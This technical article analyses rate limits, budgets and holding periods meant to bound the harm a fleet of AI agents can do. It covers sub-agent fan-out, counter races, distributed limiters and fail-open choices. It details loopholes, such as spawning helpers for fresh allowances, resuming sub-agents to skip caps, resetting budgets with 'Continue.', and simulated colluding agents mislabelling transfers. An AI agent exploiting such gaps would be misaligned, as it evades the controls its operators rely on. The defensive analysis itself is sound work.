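| Session | Anyone who can open a session, sometimes including agents | Other agents in the session |
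| Agent | Any person, script or agent that can start agents | Other tasks given to that agent |
| User | Anyone who can register another user | The user and all their agents |
| API key | Anyone who can create keys | Every program that uses the key |
| Organisation | Anyone who can open another account with the provider | Every team in the organisation |
| Target resource, such as a mailbox | Anyone who can get access to another mailbox | Everyone who sends from the mailbox, including its owner |

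A cap on each call, such as ten recipients per email, limits how much one mistaken call can do but not the total across calls. A cap on each agent also limits the total if the number of agents is fixed. It fails when an agent can start helpers, because each helper gets a fresh allowance.

Limits are harder to get around when they apply to a larger unit, such as a whole organisation. Anthropic counts usage by organisation, so creating more API keys doesn't raise a customer's limit. A customer could open more accounts, but Anthropic may give new organisations lower limits and raise them as they build up a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse. Ten new accounts may together get much less than ten times the standard limit.

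A limit on the resource itself is the most reliable when work is split across many agents. For example, a mail service that allows 60 emails a minute from a mailbox counts every email sent from it, whichever agent requested it. An agent that starts 100 helpers creates 100 new agent identities, but they all share the mailbox's limit. The limiter doesn't need to track how many agents exist or which agent started which.

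Counting by account often fits the way agents log in. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, all the agents in a session share one set of stored credentials, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. A mail service that counts by account therefore treats them as one sender, without extra work by the developer.

If a faulty agent uses up a mailbox's allowance, the owner's own messages fail as well. The mail service can avoid this by counting the agents' messages separately from the owner's, provided the agents log in with their own credential. A company that gives its agents access to 100 mailboxes has 100 separate allowances, so it also needs a limit across all of them. A limit applies only to messages that pass through it, so a cap inside a mail tool doesn't restrict an agent that can reach the mail server another way.

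### Limits inside limits

An operator can limit each agent and the whole group at the same time. If the group's bucket holds B credits and regains R a second, and agent i has a bucket of size bᵢ and rate rᵢ, the most the group can do in t seconds is

min(B + Rt, Σ(bᵢ + rᵢt)).

In the example, the inner limits allow a single faulty agent to send at most 10 emails at once and 20 in any minute. If all 100 agents fail together, the outer limit allows them to send at most 50 at once and 110 in any minute.

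Anthropic uses this arrangement for the workspaces within a customer's account. In its example, an organisation has a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000. The other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000 and anything the limited one leaves unused. The organisation-wide limit always applies, even if the workspace limits add up to more, so three workspaces with limits of 30,000 each would still share 40,000 tokens a minute.

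A workspace's guaranteed share is the organisation's limit minus the limits of all the other workspaces. If the organisation's limit is 40,000 and two workspaces are limited to 30,000 each, each is guaranteed 10,000. If a third workspace has the same limit, none is guaranteed anything, because any two can use up the 40,000. Limiting all three to 15,000 would guarantee each of them 10,000. A workspace with no limit of its own can use the organisation's whole allowance, so leaving one unlimited removes the guarantee for all the others.

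### Creating agents and running them

When limits apply to each agent, the combined limit depends on the number of agents. Developers now publish caps on that number too. The caps below come from Anthropic's documentation, OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, and Cloudflare's *Limits*. OpenClaw is a program for running AI agents, and a sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.

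| Product | Agents at once, by default | Cap on creating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sub-agents | 20 running per session | None over a session |
| Claude Code workflows | 16 running per run; the user can raise this to 256 | 1,000 per run |
| Claude Managed Agents sub-agents | 25 per session, including idle ones | No total given |
| OpenClaw sub-agents | 5 active for each session that starts them | No total given |
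| OpenClaw swarm group | 32 running | 200 per group |
| Cloudflare agents | Tens of millions or more per account | About 250,000 or more definitions |

In Claude Code, a workflow is a script that Claude writes to start agents and combine their results. Anthropic describes workflows as suited to dozens or hundreds of agents per run, but by default it advises Claude to aim for fewer than ten. Claude Code shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents, but lets the run continue.

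Cloudflare's figure is a capacity, and its agents are much lighter, each a small program with its own stored data that can wait indefinitely for a reply from a model or a database. But an account that actually ran ten million of them, each limited to one email an hour, could still send ten million emails an hour.

A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't limit how many can run one after another. Suppose each of Claude Code's sub-agents has its own 10-credit bucket, sends ten emails and finishes within ten seconds. If Claude replaces each one as it finishes, 20 slots allow 120 sub-agents a minute, which send 1,200 emails with no more than 20 running at once. If the original 20 had kept going, they could have sent at most 400 in that minute.

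The general bound needs both numbers. If at most c agents can run at once and at most g can start during an interval of t seconds, the group can take at most

b(c + g) + crt

actions in that interval. At most c agents are already running when the interval begins and g more start during it, and each brings at most b credits. Only c agents at a time can regain credits. A Claude Code workflow with 16 agents at a time and 1,000 in total could therefore send at most 19,600 emails in an hour, of which 10,000 come from full buckets. Anthropic says the cap of 1,000 is there to prevent runaway loops. It applies to each run, and in a mode called ultracode one request from the user can lead to several runs in a row.

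Claude Managed Agents also limits each organisation to 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions or other objects. If a mail tool gave every new session a 10-credit bucket, 300 new sessions could send 3,000 emails at once. Those sessions could also hold 7,500 sub-agents, so a tool that gave each sub-agent its own bucket could let through another 75,000 emails. When developers create a session, they can set a budget that caps the total spending of all its agents and pauses workflow runs when the money runs out.

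Sub-agents can often start their own sub-agents, and then it matters where the cap applies. Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents by default, but all of them share the session's 20 slots. In OpenClaw, each sub-agent that starts others gets a new allowance. OpenClaw describes the cap of five active children as a way to prevent runaway fan-out from a single orchestrator, meaning an agent that hands out work. With five children each and five layers, the defaults permit

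5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

sub-agents under one main agent, although the computer they share might run out of memory much sooner. With a 10-credit bucket for each, they could send 39,050 emails at once.

Caps on running agents also have exceptions. Claude Code checks its 20-agent limit when Claude starts a new sub-agent, but Anthropic notes that resuming a finished one skips the check and can push the number above 20. Agents in workflows and agent teams have their own limits, and ultracode turns off the 20-agent limit. Someone who sets the limit to five to contain a risky task could still have 16 workflow agents running.

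In OpenClaw, sub-agents keep running after their parent finishes or times out, but explicitly stopping the parent's run cancels them too. A time limit on the main agent alone could therefore leave thousands of sub-agents running.

### Eleven agents on one API key

Agents that share an allowance can fail even when nobody is trying to misuse it. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe running 11 Claude Code agents in parallel on 15 April 2026. The agents shared one Anthropic API key and one network proxy, a program that passes their requests on. Three failed, two because a connection was reset and one because of a server error. Each of the three had used about 45,000 model tokens. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

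HiveMind is a scheduler that sits between the agents and the model. It adaptively caps the number of requests in flight, tracks the provider's rate limits, gives each agent a token budget, and queues work by priority. When a request fails for a temporary reason, HiveMind retries it without passing the error to the agent. Retries go through the same queue, so if the provider rejects requests from ten agents at once, they aren't all retried at the same moment.

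To test HiveMind, the researchers ran 5 to 50 simulated agents against a mock server that imitated a model provider's limits and errors. Five uncoordinated agents sharing a limit of 50 requests a minute all finished. In the six scenarios with ten or more agents, 72–100% of the uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0–18% under HiveMind.

Capping simultaneous requests was not enough to keep the agents running. In a simulation of the original incident, nine of the 11 agents failed when HiveMind used only that cap, and seven failed when it used everything except retries. A cap can't repair a dropped connection, and the simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from.

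Eight of 11 uncoordinated agents failed on the mock server, compared with three of 11 in the real incident it simulated. Results also varied between runs. With every HiveMind feature on, two of the 11 agents failed in the main test, but none failed with the same setup in the test that measured the effect of switching features off. When Agyemang and colleagues ran ten agents on real models on a local machine, all ten finished with or without the scheduler, because the local servers queued requests themselves. The incident shows that some agents sharing a key can fail while others finish, but the very high failure rates come from the mock server.

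These tests measured completed work, not harm prevented. If the 11 agents had been sending unwanted emails, a scheduler that kept them all running would have helped them send more. HiveMind's token budget would eventually stop each agent, but HiveMind does not coordinate their tool calls.

Restarting a job after an agent fails can repeat work that other agents had already finished. If a Claude Code workflow starts agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, relaunching it reuses A's result but runs B, C and D again, even if C and D had finished. In a run of 100 agents that each send one email, a failure in the second could lead to 98 duplicate emails. Hitting a shared usage limit can cause such a failure, because workflows pause until the limit resets only under certain conditions.

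### When one agent uses up the allowance

A shared bucket that admits requests in order of arrival favours the agents that send the most. Suppose 99 agents each try to send one email a minute and a faulty one tries 900 times a minute, all at random moments. The shared bucket regains 60 credits a minute. After the initial burst, the faulty agent gets about 54 of them and the other 99 share about six. An attacker who takes over one agent could use this to block most of the other agents' emails.

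OpenClaw gives each session a separate allowance so that a busy session can't take another's slots, but the total allowance once again grows with the number of sessions. Other methods keep the total fixed and change how the agents divide it.

The operator can cap each agent inside the shared limit. With a cap of ten emails a minute, the faulty agent leaves 50 credits for the other 99 agents, so they can send about half of what they want. The operator can also reserve a share for important work, such as 20 of the 60 credits for agents that answer customers. Those credits go unused when there are no customers to answer, unless other agents may borrow them. In Anthropic's workspace example, other workspaces can borrow what the limited workspace leaves, but the limited workspace can't go above 30,000 even when the others are idle.

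Priorities determine which tasks run first when capacity is short. HiveMind has four levels, from critical to low. Within a level, it runs the task with the smallest estimated token use first and breaks ties by age. Urgent work gets through quickly, but a long, low-priority task could wait indefinitely while shorter or more important ones keep arriving. The operator should set the priorities, because a faulty agent that could choose its own might mark everything critical.

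Fair queueing keeps a separate queue for each agent and serves the queues in turn. Le Boudec and Thiran cover an idealised form called generalised processor sharing, and Kubernetes uses a version of fair queueing to stop one program from crowding out others. When all 100 agents are waiting to share 60 credits a minute, each can send 36 emails an hour, and the faulty agent's extra attempts only lengthen its own queue. If only 29 of the others are active, each can send its one email a minute and the faulty agent gets the remaining 31 credits. Because unused credits go to the agents still waiting, a faulty agent can send at almost the full rate when the others are quiet.

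Fair queueing also depends on the choice of key. If the limiter keeps one queue per agent, a faulty agent that starts 100 helpers has 101 of the 200 queues and gets just over half of the credits. Keeping one queue for each user, or for each task that a person started, prevents this. The shared bucket limits the whole group to 50 emails at once, however the agents divide the credits.

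## Does a limit hold when many calls arrive at the same moment?

A limit holds under simultaneous calls only if the limiter checks and updates its count in one indivisible step and every server uses the same count. The envelopes derived so far assume that the count already includes every earlier admission when a new call arrives. In practice, checks can overlap, servers can keep separate counts, and the limiter can fail.

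### Twenty calls for one place

A simple limiter reads the stored count, compares it with the limit and then writes a new count. Any other call checked before that write is compared against the old count, so several calls can take the same remaining place. Suppose a limit of 60 emails a minute has room for one more, and an agent makes 20 calls at once, each sending one email. The stored count can then be wrong in two ways, depending on how the program writes it.

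| Time | Event | Count if each call adds one | Count if each call writes "59 + 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 20 calls arrive | 59 | 59 |
| 1 ms | All 20 read the count and find a free place | 59 | 59 |
| 2 ms | All 20 record themselves | 79 | 60 |
| 3 ms | All 20 emails go out | 79 | 60 |

Both versions send 79 emails in the minute, but the second also leaves 19 of them uncounted. Guan gives a smaller example, in which two calls both read 31 and both write 32. If the agent sends emails in groups of 20 from the start of the minute, each group raises the count by only one, so a limit of 60 can admit 1,200 emails.

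If every admitted call is eventually counted, and at most m calls can be between checking and recording at any moment, a limit of N admits at most N + m − 1 calls in a window. The count was at most N − 1 when the last admitted call checked it, and it left out at most m calls, including that one.

The gap can last much longer than a few milliseconds. If a program checks an agent's budget, waits for the model's reply and then records the cost, the gap lasts as long as the model takes to answer. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 software projects, and identifies a race between parallel agents in 11 catalogue entries. In Khan's tests of that pattern, a program without a lock overspent in all 30 trials. A counter with a lock, which makes other tasks wait until the current one finishes its update, did not overspend in any of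 30 trials.

Khan collected the cases from public GitHub issues, so they don't show how common the error is. Two raters also agreed only moderately on the cause of each case. The tests are clearer evidence that the lock matters. Khan also wrote a library in the Rust programming language that gives each sub-agent its own slice of the budget. Code that tries to spend the same slice twice doesn't compile, so a developer can't cause the race by forgetting a lock.

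### One indivisible step

Guan's repair uses Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory and can run small scripts. One script carries out every step of the sliding-window log, and Redis runs no other script until it finishes. With 59 emails on record, the first of the 20 scripts records the sixtieth, so the limit has already been reached when the other 19 run.

Some databases offer other ways to do this. In a compare-and-set update, the database writes the new count only if the old one hasn't changed since the program read it. If the count has changed, the program has to read it again and retry. For a fixed window, the limiter can also add one first and then test the number the database returns. The 20 calls would receive the numbers 60 to 79, and only the call that received 60 would pass, although the refused calls would also be added to the count.

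A call that must pass several limits has to be checked against all of them in one step. For example, a mail tool might limit each agent and also the whole group. Redis Cluster, which runs Redis on several machines, may store the two counts on different machines. Guan notes that a hash tag, a label in the keys' names, can keep related keys together so that one operation can use both.

Programs can also crash between taking a credit and finishing the action. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents. Its preflight check holds no quota; the system stores a separate reservation before it starts an operation. It releases the reservation if it can establish that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum against the quota. When a connection to a mail server drops before the reply arrives, the agent may therefore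 lose one credit for an email that was never sent. Returning the credit could let the agent send an extra email every time the connection drops.

### Several servers, one limit

A large service runs its limiter on many servers, and an agent's calls may reach any of them. If k servers each enforce the full limit, together they allow k times as many calls. Four servers, each with a 60-credit bucket that regains one credit a second, allow 240 emails at once and 480 in a minute. This isn't visible in the setting, because each server correctly enforces "60 a minute". According to LiteLLM's *Proxy*, part of the manual for a gateway to language models, a company that runs several copies of the gateway has to add Redis so that the copies share their rate-limit counts.

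Giving each server a fixed share of the credits restores the bound, but it has the same drawback as giving each agent a fixed share. If each of the four servers held 15 credits, an agent whose calls all reached one server could send only 15 emails at once, even if the other three servers were idle.

A central counter avoids both problems, but every request requires a message to it, and the counter has to survive failures. Redis Cluster confirms each change before copying it to a backup machine. If the main machine admits 60 emails and crashes before copying any of those changes, the backup starts from zero and can admit 60 more. A network fault can also leave two machines each acting as the main one and admitting requests.

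Servers can contact the counter less often by leasing credits in blocks. Each server takes, say, ten credits from the central bucket and spends them without asking again. If k servers can each hold up to L unspent credits, the most they can admit in t seconds is

b + rt + kL.

The servers may already hold kL credits when the interval begins, and the central bucket can supply at most b + rt more. If the central bucket holds 60 credits and four servers hold ten each, the servers can admit 100 emails at once. An operator who wants at most 60 can cut the central bucket to 20 credits. A busy server can't use an idle server's credits until the idle server returns them or they expire.

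Another design lets each server decide from its own copy of the count and exchange updates periodically. API7's *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances* gives the error for steady traffic as about

(N − 1) × r × s

extra requests per window, where N is the number of servers, r is the number of requests each receives per second, and s is the time between exchanges. Each server misses only what the others have admitted since the last exchange. API7 tested two servers that received 800 requests a second between them and exchanged counts every 0.2 seconds. The formula predicts 80 extra requests. Under a fixed-window limit of 500 a second, the servers admitted about 579.

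With sliding windows, the servers can make up for an overshoot by admitting fewer requests later. Under a limit of 1,000 requests per ten seconds, API7's servers went 8.2% over in the first window but only 0.2% over across the whole 90-second test. With fixed windows, they went about 8.5% over in every window. The correction keeps the average close to the limit, which suits a service worried about load, but it can't unsend emails that the excess requests have already sent. With either kind of window, API7's worst case for a sudden burst is that every server admits the full limit before the first exchange.

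Databricks, which sells data-processing software, considered having its programs fetch credits in advance, but found awkward cases when a program started, when credits expired and when they ran out, according to ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks*. It chose instead to admit requests by default and report them afterwards. A program refuses a request only if the response to an earlier report indicated that it should. Guan attributes a tenfold improvement in the slowest response times to this design. But when an agent has been idle, the limiter has no such response to act on, so the agent's first burst can include as many requests as it can send before a response comes back.

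The table shows the largest initial burst when four servers share a limit of 60 emails a minute with a burst of 60.

| Arrangement | Most emails at once | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full limit on each server | 240 | Burst grows with every server |
| A quarter of the limit on each | 60 | A busy server can't use idle servers' credits |
| Central counter, indivisible update | 60 | One message to the counter per request |
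| Leased blocks of ten, 60 credits in the centre | 100 | Credits can sit unused |
| Periodic exchange of counts | 240 | Servers learn of a burst too late |
| Admit first, report later | No fixed maximum | First burst depends on the agent's speed |

### An experiment with 490 limiters

In *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007) tried to cap a customer's total network traffic across several sites by making many limiters behave like one token bucket, without a central counter. With ten sites and a cap of 100 megabits a second, enforcing the full cap at each site could let through a gigabit a second in total. Dividing the cap equally would hold each site to ten megabits a second, even when the others had little traffic.

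In their system, each limiter measures its local traffic and regularly sends the result to a few others chosen at random, so that estimates spread through the network. They compared three ways to use the estimates:

- A global token bucket refills at the full rate on every limiter, and each limiter also removes credits for the traffic it believes the others are carrying.
- Global random drop discards packets with probability (demand − limit)/demand. If total demand is 15 megabits a second and the limit is ten, each limiter drops about a third of its packets.
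- Flow proportional share gives each limiter a token bucket with its own rate. The limiters adjust these rates according to how many connections at each site could use more bandwidth.

In the first test, two limiters shared a cap of ten megabits a second, with three connections at one site and seven at the other. All three methods kept to the cap over one-second periods. Over periods of a tenth of a second, flow proportional share matched a single token bucket, but the other two methods let through larger bursts. One of those two, the global token bucket, also gave almost all the bandwidth to the site with seven connections.

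Raghavan and colleagues then increased the number of limiters to 490 under a cap of 50 megabits a second. Flow proportional share still held the total close to the cap, and its messages used bandwidth equal to less than 3% of the cap. Random drop failed to hold the total to the cap with more than 50 limiters, because its traffic estimates went out of date too quickly.

The method that scaled best depends on TCP, the internet protocol that makes a sender slow down when packets go missing. An agent's mail tool may not slow down when a limiter refuses its calls, and a burst of emails can be over before the limiters exchange any estimates. Raghavan and colleagues say that a distributed limiter can't be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because news of a change at one site takes time to reach the others. The experiment is good evidence that distributed limiters can hold an average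 rate, but the operator still needs a central counter, or shares of the limit fixed in advance, to put a firm cap on the first burst.

### Throttles as targets

AWS's *Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* describes the service's throttles as "targets rather than guaranteed request ceilings". AWS says factors other than the token bucket's burst allowance can also cause overruns. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* gives the same warning about quotas.

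A customer set a limit of 20 requests a second and sent 100 calls at once, as described in *How precise is API Gateway throttling?*, a question on AWS's support forum from about 2022. Usually about 80 got through, and sometimes all 100 did. The post doesn't give the separate burst setting, so a large bucket may explain part of the excess.

AWS gave another explanation in its reply. The calls probably reached different machines, which took a few seconds to share their counts. The shared balance then went below zero, and the gateway would refuse every request until the balance recovered. If 80 calls passed against a bucket of 20, the balance would be −60, and at 20 credits a second it would return to zero in three seconds. The average rate stays near the target, as with a loose token bucket, but the first burst is four times what the customer expected.

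### Admit or refuse when the limiter fails

When a limiter can't check a request, it can either admit it (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). The AgentCore gateway fails open by default, and Guan also prefers losing some counts to refusing all legitimate traffic.

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows how much disruption can follow when a failed quota check blocks requests. Ventrata, whose checkout was disrupted, reproduces Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The software that checks quotas and permissions for Google's services read a policy with blank fields and crashed, so requests failed around the world. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished disabling the faulty check within 40 minutes. Recovery in one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded their shared database. ITPro's *Google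 pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the effects lasted from just before 11 a.m. until after 6 p.m. Pacific time. Google promised to redesign the software so that it would fail open.

That choice makes sense for a service whose customers mostly send harmless requests. With an agent that sends email, the comparison can go the other way. Let C be the cost of stopping the agent's work during an outage, H the extra harm a malfunctioning agent could do without its limit, and p the chance that it malfunctions during the outage. Refusing is cheaper on average when

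p × H > C.

Suppose the limiter is down for 40 minutes and a faulty agent sends five emails a second. The agent sends 12,000 emails, whereas the earlier pair of buckets, with 5 and 60 credits, would have allowed 100. If each extra email costs $10 to put right, H is $119,000. If 40 minutes without replies costs the company $500, refusing emails is cheaper once p exceeds about 0.4%. The operator shouldn't estimate p from ordinary days, because a runaway agent's calls may have overloaded the limiter in the first place.

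The same company can choose differently for each tool. If its limiter fails, it might let agents keep reading documents but stop them from sending mail or deleting records. It can also fall back to a smaller local limit. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that a limiter cut off from all the others should enforce 1/N of the total, where N is the number of limiters. Four mail servers would each fall back to 15 emails a minute, which keeps the combined rate at 60. Their local buckets should start empty, or the switch would allow another burst of 60.

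### The delay before a new limit applies

An operator may try to stop a faulty agent by setting its limit to zero. On AgentCore gateway, this change can take up to 30 seconds, during which the gateway still enforces the old limit. In that time, a full 60-credit bucket that regains one credit a second permits 90 more emails, and an empty one permits 30. The pair of buckets with 5 and 60 credits permits eight at most. A new limit has no effect while the gateway is still setting it up, so the operator should create it before the agent starts work.

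Leased credits add to the delay. If four servers each hold ten credits, they can admit another 40 emails after the central bucket has closed, unless the operator can cancel those credits.

Faster updates also spread mistakes faster. Google's faulty policy reached every region within seconds, so the crash was global. Google now plans to roll out such changes gradually and check for problems while doing so. That makes a bad setting less dangerous, but a company trying to stop an agent needs the new limit to apply everywhere immediately.

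### Measuring a limiter's real burst

An operator can measure these errors directly, using a fake mail server that records each message's arrival time and delivers nothing. LiteLLM publishes a similar test for its own software, which sends 600 requests a minute through a router limited to 200 and can use a fake model server. For a mail limit of 60 a minute on four servers, the test could run as follows:

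1. Leave the agent's key unused until its allowance is full.
2. Prepare 500 calls on separate connections, so that they reach all four servers, and release them together. A test with only 60 calls couldn't reveal an overshoot.
3. Count the messages at the fake mail server in the first second and in the busiest 60 seconds, then compare the totals with the envelope. The caller's success messages are less reliable, because an email may go out even if the reply gets lost.
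4. Repeat the test and keep the highest totals. If a race appears in one run out of 20, 60 runs have about a 95% chance of catching it.
5. Disconnect the limiter's database and run the test again to see whether the limiter fails open.
6. Reconnect it, start a steady stream of calls, set the limit to zero and measure how long messages keep arriving.

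## What must a limit count in order to bound harm?

Suppose each unit that a limiter counts can do at most h of harm, and someone stops the agent T seconds after its first harmful action. A token bucket with capacity b and a refill rate of r tokens per second then limits the total harm to h(b + rT). This bound is of little use if one counted request can do unlimited damage, or if weeks pass before anyone notices the harm. An operator can cap the damage from one request by deducting tokens according to its effects, and can cap slow, unnoticed harm by setting a total allowance that only a person can renew.

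### Deriving the bound

The stopping time, T, runs from the moment the limiter admits the first harmful action until the limiter or a person has stopped further ones. In that time a token bucket admits at most b + rT units, so

harm ≤ h(b + rT).

For any other design, the bound is h times the envelope at T. For example, a sliding-window log of 60 emails a minute admits up to 600 in ten minutes.

Calls still in flight at the end add nothing to the bound, because the limiter counted them when it admitted them. But if Q actions are waiting for release when someone stops the agent, and nobody clears the queue, the bound becomes h(b + rT + Q).

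If it takes ten minutes to stop the emails, a bucket that holds 60 credits and regains one a second allows 660 of them, while a bucket that holds 5 and regains one a minute allows 15. If each unwanted email costs $10 to fix, the worst cases are $6,600 and $150.

The refill adds more to the total than the initial burst does once the stopping time exceeds b/r, which is 60 seconds for the larger bucket.

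OWASP recommends monitoring alongside rate limits. A limit reduces how many bad actions an agent can take in any period, which gives the people monitoring it a better chance of finding them before the damage is serious. Monitoring also shortens T, the time it takes to find those actions.

The stopping time includes the delay before a stop takes effect, which can be long even when the stop is automated. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that Google's spending caps for its Gemini models take about ten minutes to act, and that customers pay for usage in the meantime. One developer reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, even after deleting every API key. At that rate, a ten-minute delay adds $100 in charges.

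### Two ways the bound fails

A limit on requests bounds harm only if the harm from each request is bounded. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes software for coordinating several agents, gives the example of a command that deletes a database, which can't be recovered unless someone copied the data first. A limit of one request a day would still let an agent run that command.

Many ordinary requests also have large effects. GitHub lets a signed-in user make 3,000 requests a minute to its large-file storage service. Each request handles 100 files by default, so the limit allows 300,000 files a minute. Nambi (2026) writes in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that a five-word prompt to an AI service can set off complex and expensive operations. Customers can therefore no longer usefully estimate their bill from requests per second.

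The bound also fails when T is long, because any steady refill adds up. The bucket that allowed only 15 emails in ten minutes allows 86,405 in 60 days. Khan describes the same problem with money, where a retry loop that spends a few cents per attempt can cost thousands of dollars before an operator notices. At five cents a minute, a loop costs $4,320 in 60 days without producing a burst.

### Charging for effects

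Amazon's EC2 service uses two token buckets to limit some operations on its virtual servers, called instances. According to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, one bucket counts requests and the other counts the instances they affect. For launches, the second bucket holds 1,000 credits and refills at two per second. A full bucket allows one request for 1,000 instances or four requests for 250 each.

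| Operation | Credits held | Refill per second | Most instances in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch or start | 1,000 | 2 | 2,200 |
| Stop or terminate | 1,000 | 20 | 13,000 |

The request bucket for launches holds 5 credits and refills at two per second, which allows 1,205 requests in ten minutes. If each request could launch 1,000 instances and no other limit applied, those requests could launch about 1.2 million instances. The instance bucket limits the total to 2,200, and its capacity limits any single request to 1,000.

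These settings protect the service and share it fairly among customers, but they aren't based on how much harm a customer could suffer. A customer can terminate almost six times as many instances in ten minutes as it can launch. The higher limit makes sense for Amazon because termination frees machines, but termination can also destroy a customer's data. The bucket for deleting snapshots, which are backup copies of disks, holds 100 credits and regains five a second, so a faulty agent could delete 3,100 backups in ten minutes. Each AWS Region has separate limits, so an agent with access to four Regions could terminate 52,000 instances in the same period.

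Email services can limit effects by counting recipients. AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits* explains that a message to ten people uses ten units of the sender's quota on Amazon's email service. The daily quota always covers the previous 24 hours, as a sliding-window log does. A new account in the service's restricted "sandbox" can send only 200 messages in 24 hours.

GitHub limits simultaneous requests and processor time, and also allows 900 points a minute on its main programming interface. Most requests that read data count as one point, and most that create, change or delete something count as five, so a program can make 900 such reads or 180 such changes a minute.

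Points and processor time measure load on GitHub's servers better than they measure harm. Under the standard point values, deleting an entire project would use the same five points as removing a label. GitHub's separate limit on new content comes closer to counting what other people see. It also counts content created through the website, so an agent can't gain a second allowance by switching from the programming interface to a browser.

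### Charging for losses

Two effects of the same kind can differ greatly in the harm they do. Cancelling a draft order causes almost no loss, while signing a long-term contract may bind a company for years. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposes counting the loss each action is expected to leave after every attempt at recovery. All of a company's agents share one budget for this loss, and the system refuses any action that would take the total over it.

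Mohammadi tested this by simulating 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss. On average, the company recovered 75% of an order's value. In 95% of cases it lost no more than 52%, so each order counted against the budget at 52% of its price. A supplier's price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once.

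When each agent had only its own limit, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents, the factor rose to 48. The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in every run. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the budget admitted $459,000 of it, however small the orders were.

These results depend on accurate prices, because a price is an estimate of h. When Mohammadi halved the prices, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Prices four times too high let through only 5% of the value the agents proposed to spend. It is safer to set prices too high than too low, because people notice when an agent can't buy anything, but they get no warning that prices are too low until the money has gone.

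A single event can also make many losses worse at once. In one test, the alert that triggered the purchases also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Similarly, one misdirected message from an email agent may cost $10 to correct, but 500 copies may lead a regulator to intervene.

Neither the agent nor the tools it calls should decide how much an action counts against the limit. When colluding agents in the simulation labelled non-refundable transfers as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system that uses a tool's permissions to determine how far the tool's effects can be undone. A tool may declare its effects harder to undo than the system determined, but if it declares them easier to undo, the system won't start.

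A limit should count an operation without a known price at the maximum price. Mohammadi's design does this, but some current products do the opposite. Docker, for example, lets developers cap the cost, model tokens and time of an agent's run, but a model without a known price doesn't count toward the cost cap. An agent that uses such a model needs a cap on tokens or time.

### Totals that a person renews

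A total that never refills by itself bounds slow harm. If the agent can use at most B units before a person renews the allowance, then

harm ≤ h × min(b + rT, B).

With B = 40, the agent that could send 86,405 emails in 60 days sends at most 40.

Prepaid credit limits a customer's total spending to their balance. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says that a customer who runs out of credit can't call the models until they add more. If the customer turns on auto-reload, which buys credit whenever the balance falls below a chosen level, the balance no longer caps the total.

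Monthly spending caps refill on a schedule. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard limit that blocks requests until someone raises it or the next monthly cycle begins. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says its caps lift automatically at the start of each month. Like any fixed window, a monthly cap can allow twice its amount in spending around the reset.

People can also renew a limit too generously. If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap by hand, it doesn't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. An administrator who lifts the cap to get a service working again may therefore leave a faulty agent uncapped for the rest of the month. It is safer to grant a fixed additional amount.

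AWS is releasing a stricter version to a limited number of customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses it until someone raises the limit. Some of the safeguards are themselves destructive. If nobody acts within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. An optional control stops the most expensive resources a few days before the project would reach its limit. This can delete a customised AI model, which the customer would then have to retrain.

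A developer can also set a maximum for each task. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes two such settings, one for turns and one for dollars, and neither has a limit by default. The dollar cap includes spending by sub-agents. A cap on turns doesn't limit the number of tool calls, since one turn can contain many.

Such maximums limit a task only while the software treats it as the same task. Anthropic notes that clearing the conversation resets the dollar budget, and that spending from before a resumed session doesn't count toward the new cap. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a separate feature that shows the model a countdown of its remaining model tokens. This budget is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and a message as short as "Continue." starts a new one.

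GitHub sets low limits on actions that could start more agents. Its *Rate Limiting Controls* covers workflows in which an agent handles jobs such as answering bug reports. By default, each run of such a workflow may assign work to one other agent and start one other workflow. If each agent could instead start three others, a single agent would lead to 59,049 agents in the tenth generation after it.

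The number of tasks needs its own limit. A maximum of 20 emails per task still allows 2,400 emails a day if five tasks start every hour. GitHub can limit how often each user starts a workflow, but by default the limit exempts everyone with permission to change the project. An agent that runs under a developer's account would be exempt too.

A dollar cap on model usage limits emails only indirectly, so a total limit meant to bound the harm from emails should count recipients.

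### Time to cancel

A holding period gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. If every email waits D seconds in an outbox, and someone stops the agent and empties the outbox T seconds after the first harmful request, nothing leaves when T is less than D. If T is longer, the number that leave is at most

b + r(T − D).

If a sender starts with 5 credits, regains one each minute, and has every email held for 15 minutes, an owner who steps in after 10 minutes can cancel all 15 emails queued so far. After 20 minutes, the owner can still cancel 15, but another 10 have already gone out.

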